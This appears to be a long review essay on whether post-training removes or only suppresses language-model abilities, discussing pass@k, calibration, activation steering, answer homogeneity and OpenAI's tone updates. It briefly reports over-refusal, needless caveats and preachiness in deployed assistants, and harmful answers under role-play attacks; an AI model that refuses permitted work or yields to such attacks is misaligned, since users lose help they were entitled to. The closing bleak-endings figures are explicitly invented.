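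This control would be hard to apply to a commercial assistant because it requires a comparable model that never learned, say, to write free verse. A more practical control is to give the base model the same retraining. Both models can then learn whatever the retraining teaches, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from post-training. Sorensen and colleagues have results for both starting points, and the small gaps between them are the best evidence here that little was lost. Dierking and colleagues did not give the untrained Llama recognition tuning, so their experiment lacks this comparison.

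Another approach is to retrain a model so briefly that the training could hardly teach the ability from nothing. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied models that had learned to reason from repeated solutions and then reasoned much worse after further training. The researchers decided in advance to count the reasoning as suppressed, not lost, if five updates on worked solutions closed three quarters of the gap. Twenty updates closed 97 to 98% of it, and the researchers dropped their claim that the models had lost more than a habit.

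A gentler intervention without such training had recovered only 41% of the loss in one case and 6.5% in another. These results met the earlier criterion for lost competence, so stopping there would have led to the wrong conclusion. All the training was confined to a small set of added parameters while the original weights stayed frozen, so this was a favourable case for recovery.

Recovery may also depend on how long the harmful training lasted. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the omitted rules, but they could still interpret such text and predict what came next. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

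The two kinds of forgetting responded differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Halving it roughly doubled the time before the models stopped using the deleted rules, but quadrupled the time before they stopped understanding them. A lower learning rate therefore leaves a longer period in which a behaviour has disappeared but the model could still recover it. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of understanding. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one of its languages, but it is unknown how close post-training brings a large assistant to this later loss.

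## Task scores, probabilities and internal activity

Retraining a model leaves some doubt about whether the training restored an ability or taught it again. Researchers can avoid that doubt by measuring the chat model without retraining it. They can score it on tasks with checkable answers, look at the probabilities it assigns to words, or examine its internal activity. These measurements also depend much less on whether a judge likes how an answer sounds.

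### The alignment tax

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used SFT and RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. But RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of language skills. The researchers called this an alignment tax and worried it would lead people to use more capable but unaligned models.

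They reduced the losses on every test by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into RLHF. One score rose above GPT-3's, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A larger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores, possibly because the penalty compares the models only on RLHF prompts, while pretraining text draws on many other skills. Since the pretraining updates were added during training, the result shows that much of the loss was avoidable, but not whether the model trained without them still had the skills.

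More recent open models show little sign of a general loss of capability. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models beat their base models on ordinary capability tests more often than they fell behind. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested Llama models on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They gave every model five worked examples and varied how randomly it sampled.

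| Model | Usual sampling | Most random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% |

The two 70B models score the same at the usual sampling setting and 12 points apart at the most random one. Changing the sampling doesn't change the knowledge stored in a model, so the larger gap must come from the base model more often sampling tokens that lead it away from a correct answer. Yang and colleagues say that sampling settings typically affect post-trained models by less than 10%, but the smaller Instruct model lost a fifth of its score.

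Equal scores can also hide differences between models. A multiple-choice exam, for example, would not detect that a model had lost the ability to write free verse. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the best models well. They also cite a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some losses do show up in scores, as when fine-tuning on short refusals lowered reasoning scores.

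### Many attempts at the same problem

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will almost certainly solve only the first.

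*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. It compares Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Tests on code and visual problems gave similar results, though those starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

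These experiments rewarded correct answers rather than answers people preferred, so the results concern RLVR and reasoning. They are not evidence that RLHF removes abilities, and they have no direct bearing on prose.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 (leaving out an ambiguous case), and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the pattern, although the AIME sample is tiny.

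They also tested whether the trained models fell behind only because their output was less random. Raising the temperature until a trained model's output was as random as the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is supposed to keep the model close to its base.

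Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model. On AIME, the base model solved nearly all the problems the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. The evidence for their broader conclusion, that current RLVR adds no new reasoning, is therefore weaker than the evidence that the pass@k curves cross.

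The crossing doesn't establish permanent loss either, because a model that produces a solution once in a thousand attempts on average would fail to produce it in 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. The finished Olmo 3 models, which were also trained on reasoning from teacher models before reinforcement learning, solved more geometry problems than their base model within sixteen attempts. SFT can therefore make a model's answers more alike while increasing the number of problems it can solve.

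*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) partly answers Yue and colleagues. Its method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, which shows that training that includes reinforcement learning need not narrow what a model can solve. But the teacher supplies outside knowledge, so reinforcement learning alone may still mostly make existing solutions more frequent. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result.

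### Lost confidence signals

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The model can state its confidence in words, or we can infer it from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) raised concerns that post-training had harmed calibration, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF generally made the probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less reliable.

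This is to be expected, because reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers pushes a model's implied confidence towards 100%, even when the model has learned nothing new about the question. Suppose the evidence in a model's training data gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%. Pretraining rewards the model for assigning those probabilities. If reinforcement learning then rewards each correct answer, the model is right 58% of the time when it chooses answers at those rates ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), and 70% of the time when it always gives the likelier one.

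Tian and colleagues tested whether chat models could still report their uncertainty. They measured implied confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. They also asked the models to state a probability, either for a single guess or for each of four guesses. The table gives the calibration error (0 is perfect) on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

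| Model | Implied | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

On trivia questions, a single guess cut GPT-4's error from 0.078 to 0.024. Recovery was weaker on questions about common misconceptions. Asking for a number made little difference there until the model also had to consider alternatives. With four guesses, GPT-4's error on these questions fell from 0.445 to 0.198.

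Calibration error doesn't measure whether a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model that guesses yes or no at random and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Tian and colleagues therefore measured how accurate the models were on the questions where they were most confident. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.820 on SciQ with implied confidence and 0.815 with stated confidence from four guesses. Its repeated answers identified the hard questions about as well as its stated confidence did, although the confidence they implied was much too high. Llama 2 Chat's stated confidence was better calibrated than its implied confidence but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.648 compared with 0.707).

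This is a useful model for other suspected losses. Asking GPT-4 a different question brings out much of its knowledge of when it is likely to be wrong, even though its implied confidence suggests that it lacks this knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that all of the knowledge was recovered, since Tian and colleagues had no access to the base models behind GPT-4, ChatGPT or Claude.

Hedging is a poor substitute for calibration, because a model trained to favour humility can sound unsure about an obvious answer while its probabilities are overconfident. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Its developers suspected that they had caused such answers by telling labelers to reward humility, which the reward model then learned to favour.

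Newer work points to preference training as a cause of the damage to calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models answering directly were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even at a billion parameters or fewer. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. SFT, like pretraining, rewards accurate probabilities, and DPO does not. The comparison covers one family of small models, but it separates SFT from preference training, which the GPT-4 comparison did not.

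*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model to correct the chat model's confidence without changing any weights. This could be practical, but its success would be weaker evidence that the chat model retained knowledge than the chat model's own stated confidence is, because the correction relies on a second model that never went through post-training.

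### The choice of the next word

Token probabilities show where a chat model differs from its base model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 Chat 7B answer 1,000 requests, always using its most probable token. At each step, they gave the base model the request and the chat model's answer so far, then recorded how high the base model ranked the chat model's next token.

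The two models ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length were mostly ranked first by the base model too. The tokens it ranked much lower tended to be stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and the start of "Remember". Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results, and the differences shrank as the answers went on. Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

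The two models' answers would be less alike than the percentages make them look. In a 100-token answer, the base model would have chosen a different token about 22 times, and one early difference can change the rest of the answer. For example, the chat model might start a list of sleep tips where the base model would have asked another question. The base model agrees so often partly because it is continuing text that the chat model has already written.

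Like the prompts that make a base model imitate an assistant, this comparison cannot detect a loss. A test for loss would measure the probability that the chat model assigns to each word of free verse written by the base model. Comparing only word rankings would also miss a large change in probability. If four possible next words have probabilities of 40, 20, 20 and 20% before post-training and 97, 1, 1 and 1% afterwards, the top-ranked word is the same, but the combined probability of the other three has fallen from 60% to 3%.

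Yang and colleagues measure that kind of change with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. For outputs of length $N$ with total entropy $H$, it is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

In the example above, the branching factor would fall from 3.8 to 1.2 for that one step. The researchers drew 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Post-training typically divided the branching factor by two to five, and by up to ten at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2.

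The size of the reduction depends on the conditions. On the MMLU science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the factor was 1.31 for the Llama 3 70B base model and 1.28 for its Instruct version. Even a low factor allows many different texts. At 1.2 choices per token, there are effectively about 80 million possible 100-token answers, though a reader might find most of them interchangeable. The factor counts token choices regardless of whether they produce a new idea or a paraphrase.

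Yang and colleagues measured how much each training stage reduced the branching factor in story writing. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a separate set of checkpoints that included RLHF, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or RLHF then lowered it to 2.17. RLHF narrowed the choice of words in that pipeline, but much less than SFT did.

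To test how post-training narrows the choice of words, researchers had the Llama 3 70B base model write answers and a small chat model supply a word wherever the base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of the supplied words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell. A few assistant-style words can thus lead a base model to predictable text that it could already produce, as in the metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues.

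Unexpected text can widen a chat model's choices without retraining. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply in both base and post-trained models, then fell again as the models kept writing. But greater uncertainty after random tokens isn't evidence that a model can still write well in a rare style.

### Inside the network

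Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text it processes. Researchers can search these activations for abilities that no longer show in the output. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* did this with small models that had learned to count letters.

The researchers first trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one. After this training it counted a badly, but it could count a again when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons. They call the small added change a wrapper, because it sits on top of an ability that is still there.

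Deleting neurons gives better evidence that a model has retained an ability than retraining does. Although the researchers used the old task to choose which neurons to remove, a handful of deletions can hardly teach a model to count. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the activations, and in most cases it could still recover the number of a's. A probe is weaker evidence, because a model may hold information that it can no longer use. For example, a probe could still detect a twist in the story models after they were trained against twists, but recognising a twist is easier than writing one.

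The probe detected the old skill less accurately when the researchers used larger updates and the new task had little in common with the old one. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes the underlying abilities, but they tested small models on mostly artificial tasks, using ordinary fine-tuning rather than RLHF. A developer who trains an assistant for longer, or with larger updates, could change those abilities.

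In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined three much larger chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and asked each character 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each character the model had actually played, then looked for the main directions in which these averages differed.

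The most important direction was similar in all three models. Reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards and ghosts towards the other. The model's ordinary assistant persona was very close to the reviewers' end, within 3% of the full range. In Gemma and Qwen, "poet" was among the five characters least like the assistant. When the researchers repeated the analysis with personality traits, they found traits such as "flippant" and "bitter" at the far end and traits such as "methodical" and "calm" at the assistant's end, which are close to what users mean when they call an assistant clinical.

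Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all the characters. Adding or subtracting a multiple of it while the model writes changes the persona without changing the weights. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but when steered away from the assistant, it claimed to come from São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. The assistant persona is therefore a strong default, but steering can still produce other voices. Theatrical prose isn't necessarily good, though, and nobody compared the steered prose with the base model's.

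The axis seems to come partly from pretraining. When the researchers fed the chat model's role-play to the Gemma base model, the main directions in its activations were nearly identical to the chat model's. Both models were processing the same text, so this shows that they represent the characters similarly, but not that they would write them equally well. Steering base models along the axis gives more direct evidence. Given the opening "My job is to", the steered models wrote more often about helping professions such as therapy and less often about religion. Llama's base model also mentioned traits such as creativity and curiosity less often in self-descriptions.

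These directions accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat responses, and Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. A chat model could keep the same map of characters and still be worse at writing as one of them.

The chat models also moved along the axis without any steering. Emotional conversations and philosophical discussions about AI drew them away from the assistant, as did requests for a particular author's voice. Because models far from the assistant gave harmful answers more often, Lu and colleagues devised a way to hold them in place. If $h$ is the activation, $v$ the axis and $\tau$ the lowest position allowed, they replace $h$ with

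$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

This changes the activation only when it is too far from the assistant, and then moves it back to the limit. It cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of the tests covered creative writing. Asking for an author's voice is one of the things that moves a model away from the assistant, so limiting that movement might make some styles harder to produce.

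## Deployed assistants and their readers

Most people use post-trained models through products such as ChatGPT, whose developers release neither the base model nor the later checkpoints. Outsiders can still measure how similar the products' answers are and see the tone change from one version to the next.

### Similar answers from different companies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They drew 50 answers to each request from every model and compared the answers' embeddings, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

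Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos, which is less surprising because they come from the same company. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the possibilities.

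The best-known example in the study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of answers, a large one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that description. They obtained 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%, so the models were more repetitive about time than two clusters would suggest. But time is an unusually strong example of repetition, since it was one of the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on 15 other models.

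Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the reference point Jiang and colleagues use, which is the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, only 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and often a length, so they will score much higher even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

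Some convergence remains, since the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But the average similarity of 0.71 between companies now looks less striking, because two different ideas would score about the same. Schaeffer and colleagues also caution that their reference point comes from model-written answers, so it could include a style that all the models share.

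Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. Many people would also compare time to a river, an ancient metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect online human answers to three requests, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the answers as a baseline.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well reward models score alternative answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that the reward models' scores matched the average ratings less well among answers of similar quality. If a reward model gives different scores to answers that people like equally, RLHF will amplify a difference that doesn't reflect human preferences. Part of this result may be a statistical effect, though, because correlations tend to fall when the scores being compared lie close together.

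### Teaching materials and personal advice

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* compares mathematics problems and comments on student essays written by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with those written by humans. The models' texts were 78% more similar in wording than the human texts, and 51% more similar in meaning, as measured with embeddings.

The models also gave students fewer kinds of work. About 49% of the human-written problems required a computation, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Problems that required analysing someone's reasoning and problems that required connecting two representations each made up less than 1% of the models' output. On essays, 48% of teachers' comments were requests for a mechanical fix, such as correcting spelling, compared with 73% of the models' comments.

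Prompting for more variety, including with verbalized sampling, only reduced the share of computation problems to 64%. Yet by the embedding measure, Gemini's problems became about as varied as the human ones (average similarity 0.342, compared with 0.347). Much of the new variety came from different numbers and vocabulary, so problems can score well on diversity and still cover a narrow set of tasks.

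*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* gives the remaining gap in variety between humans and the two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, as 66% for wording and 27% for meaning. These figures seem to be averages over all six models. The paper's detailed results put the gap for these two models at roughly 30% for wording and 15% for meaning, so they came closer to human variety than the figures in the text indicate.

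The mathematics comparison also favours the human authors. Their problems came from one planned curriculum, and the researchers had removed duplicates, while a directly prompted model wrote each problem without seeing the others. The essay comments are a fairer test because teachers and models responded to the same kind of student work. The models' comments were 45 to 98% more similar in wording than the teachers', compared with 73 to 136% for the mathematics problems.

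For personal advice, similarity matters less than whether the reply suits the situation. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with popular human replies to 1,280 Reddit posts. The researchers sorted replies by whether each one soothed or challenged the poster, and whether it helped the poster face the situation and make their own decision. The five resulting types were constructive support, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, comfort that enables a bad decision, and harshness that offers no way forward.

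Constructive support made up 46% of the human replies and between 91% and 99.8% of each model's. The effective number of reply types was 1.0 to 1.5 for the models and 3.9 for people. Using other models as judges changed the size of this gap but not its direction. Reddit users may vote for a reply because it is entertaining or cruel, so the human replies are not a standard of good advice. But a model that reassures nearly everyone will sometimes reassure someone who needs to hear that they are wrong.

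Kumar and colleagues examined the effect of training in Olmo 3 7B. Constructive support rose from 27% of replies in the base model to 70% after SFT and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% in the finished model. SFT again accounted for most of the change. Reassurance increased in the ratings of all three model judges, but the overall mix of approaches narrowed in the ratings of only one.

The researchers then tried to fix this by fine-tuning the finished model on human replies. Its range of approaches returned to the human level, but many of its challenges became cynical and some of its support became enabling. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice preferred each of these fine-tuned models to the original in only about a quarter of rankings. Similarly, in the teaching study, models fine-tuned on teachers' comments overused questions and repeated stock phrases such as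 "Why is this relevant?".

The finished Olmo model could still challenge writers constructively, but it rarely did. Given six attempts at each post, it did so at least once for only 8% of the posts that called for a challenge, compared with 97% for constructive support where that was called for. Telling the model which approach the human reply had taken roughly tripled the rate of successful challenges.

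Retraining had a larger effect. Kumar and colleagues had the model write replies, half of them with guidance from a human reply, and fine-tuned it on those closest to the human approach. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for advice quality. On posts that seemed to call for a challenge, the share of replies that offered one rose from 19% to 61%. Because the model had written the fine-tuning examples itself, it must already have been able to produce their style, at least to some extent.

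A classifier trained on the original model's activations identified 75% of the posts that called for a challenge, although only 5% of the model's replies to such posts offered a constructive challenge. The posts' wording may explain most of the classifier's result, because a classifier given only a simple representation of each post was nearly as accurate overall (60% compared with 65%). The gap between detection and replies therefore may not show that the model has knowledge it fails to use.

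In a second study, 159 people compared replies from the retrained model and the original. In 56% of comparisons, they expected the retrained model to be more helpful in the longer term. When asked which reply the advice-seeker would want now, they split almost evenly, so a developer who collected only immediate preferences would have seen no benefit from the retraining. The raters also thought the retrained model's advice was slightly more likely to cause harm. No one followed up with real advice-seekers.

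### OpenAI's changes of tone

Olmo's checkpoints are public, but for the most widely used assistants, the main evidence about tone comes from release notes and complaints. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that its answers were short and unengaging, and chief executive Sam Altman promised a less distant model, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025). OpenAI soon announced a friendlier version because users had found GPT-5 too formal. That change also drew a backlash, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

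GPT-4o, the model many of these users missed, was not a neutral standard either. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to it in April 2025 because the update made its answers overly agreeable, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The table shows what happened after August. Its sources are those notes, OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.1* (2025) and, for December, MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025).

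| Date | Model | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer and more conversational by default |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Warmer and more conversational |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer refusals, caveats and overbearing phrases |
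| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers at the end of answers |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |

Altman called the February update "not a huge change" in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" or preachy and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. Users had also called earlier versions "stiff", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026).

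OpenAI's examples show how quickly its idea of a good tone changed. In November 2025, it illustrated GPT-5.1's greater empathy with a reply to someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting. The reply ended by telling them to take a breath. In March 2026, the company gave "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of the phrases it was cutting back on.

The same examples suggest that some of the changes were small. When asked why the user couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 began its answer by reassuring them that they were not broken. GPT-5.3's answer also opens with reassurance, though the wording is less intimate. Its first sentence says that there is usually nothing wrong with people who struggle to date there, and it later calls the problem "Not a personal failure". OpenAI nevertheless says that GPT-5.3 goes straight to the answer without this reassurance.

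The change in caution is easier to see in OpenAI's example of a user who asked for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 explained at length what it could not do before giving the formulas, while GPT-5.3 agreed to help and asked about the bow, the distance and the wind. OpenAI also printed a poem by each model about a postman's last day at work. The request did not mention rhyme and neither poem rhymes, so the habit of rhyming that Gwern complained of in ChatGPT is not universal. OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show how often either model writes this way.

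OpenAI does not explain where GPT-5.2's emotional language came from, but it may have come from the company's work on users in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress more accurately and respond in supportive, grounding language. If a later model learned to use this language too widely, it might answer an ordinary dating question as if the person were in crisis. That would be an effect of training for safety and wellbeing, but nobody outside the company can test this explanation without the checkpoints.

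### Settings and written rules

Users can also change the tone. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT offered eight styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. OpenAI also began testing separate controls for warmth, concision, emoji and how easy an answer is to scan. A new setting applies to every model immediately, even mid-conversation, which suggests that it works through instructions rather than separately trained models. If so, the same weights can produce several tones. The settings don't restore a base model's range, though, because a user who picks Cynical gets a different default.

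OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. The September 2025 revision expanded the guidance on default personality and replaced the old style of refusal with safe completions. In October, OpenAI added that when a person shows signs of delusion or mania, the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing false beliefs, and that it should avoid language that could make people emotionally reliant on it. A model that follows this guidance has to be warm without being too intimate and careful without sounding evasive, so it is unsurprising that OpenAI kept adjusting the balance.

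Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also treats excessive caution as a fault, including needless caveats, uninvited moralising and refusals based on unlikely harms. Documents like these are good evidence that the developers do not want bland or preachy assistants, but much weaker evidence of how the assistants behave. For example, GPT-5.2 came out after the Model Spec's new guidance on personality and still drew complaints.

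### Why a change in a product is hard to interpret

The quick changes suggest that much of an assistant's tone is adjustable. The January update is the best evidence, because OpenAI describes it as a change to the system prompt. The other updates could have involved new training, a new prompt or both. A new model such as GPT-5.3 may also differ from its predecessor in size, data and reasoning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of preference or refusal training.

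Users may not know which model or setting produced an answer. ChatGPT can send different requests to different models, and in 2025 it routed some sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models. Paying users who reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking get a smaller model. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its answers at the Standard and Light settings, and accidentally did the same at the Extended setting until early February. A user who noticed shallower answers at the time could have mistakenly blamed RLHF for a real decline.

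Personal information can also affect tone. In OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.1 calls a stressed user Ron and refers to everything he has going on, while GPT-5.3 mentions that a user in San Francisco is about to move to New York. The same model may answer the same question more impersonally in a new account.

Complaints can reveal a problem, but they can't show how common it is. People content with an assistant have little reason to post about it, and those who found GPT-5 cold may not be the same people who found GPT-5.2 overbearing. Readers' tastes also differ, as those of experts and general readers did in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Finding out what most users think would require a developer to show different versions of an assistant to a random sample of them and publish the results.

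### Writing with an assistant

A model's sameness matters more if it carries over into what people write. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found that readers rated AI-assisted stories more highly than unassisted ones, but that the assisted stories were more alike. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept help that made the stories less varied as a group. The study compared writing with and without AI, so it does not show whether post-training caused the similarity.

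In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write essays with help from GPT-3 or its post-trained version, InstructGPT. Essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The loss of diversity came mainly from InstructGPT's suggestions, while the text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. The two models differ in SFT as well as RLHF, so the result concerns post-training as a whole. Both are also much older than the assistants people use now, whose answers are longer and could take up more of a finished essay.

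## How to test a suspected loss

Complaints about a product can suggest that a model has lost an ability. Testing this takes several experiments on that one ability, and it makes sense to start with those that need the fewest resources. The full series requires a chat model, its base model and the means to train them. Users of a closed product can usually run only the experiments that rely on prompts alone.

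| Step | If the model does well | If it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the base model | The ability existed before post-training | There may have been nothing to lose |
| 2. Test the chat model's default | The default still includes the behaviour | The default changed, but the ability may remain |
| 3. Ask for the behaviour | Only the presentation changed | A plain request is not enough |
| 4. Put examples in the prompt | The behaviour is harder to reach | These examples are not enough either |
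| 5. Draw many samples | The behaviour is rare but possible | Its rate is below a limit that depends on the number of samples |
| 6. Test recognition | The model can identify the behaviour | It may not understand the request, or may have a fixed answer |
| 7. Fine-tune lightly | The behaviour was harder to reach, if a comparison model does worse | A loss is more likely but still unproven |

### An invented example: bleak endings

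Suppose a novelist complains that a chat model can no longer write stories with bleak endings. The figures below about such stories are invented.

Before generating any stories, the researcher needs a definition that two readers would apply in the same way. An ending might count as bleak if the main character finishes worse off than they began and the last paragraph contains no consolation. "Dark" would be too vague, because readers could change what they mean by it after seeing the results. The researcher also sets a minimum quality score, such as an average of 3 out of 5 from readers who don't know which model wrote the story. Otherwise, an incoherent base-model story would count as a success if it met the definition of bleak.

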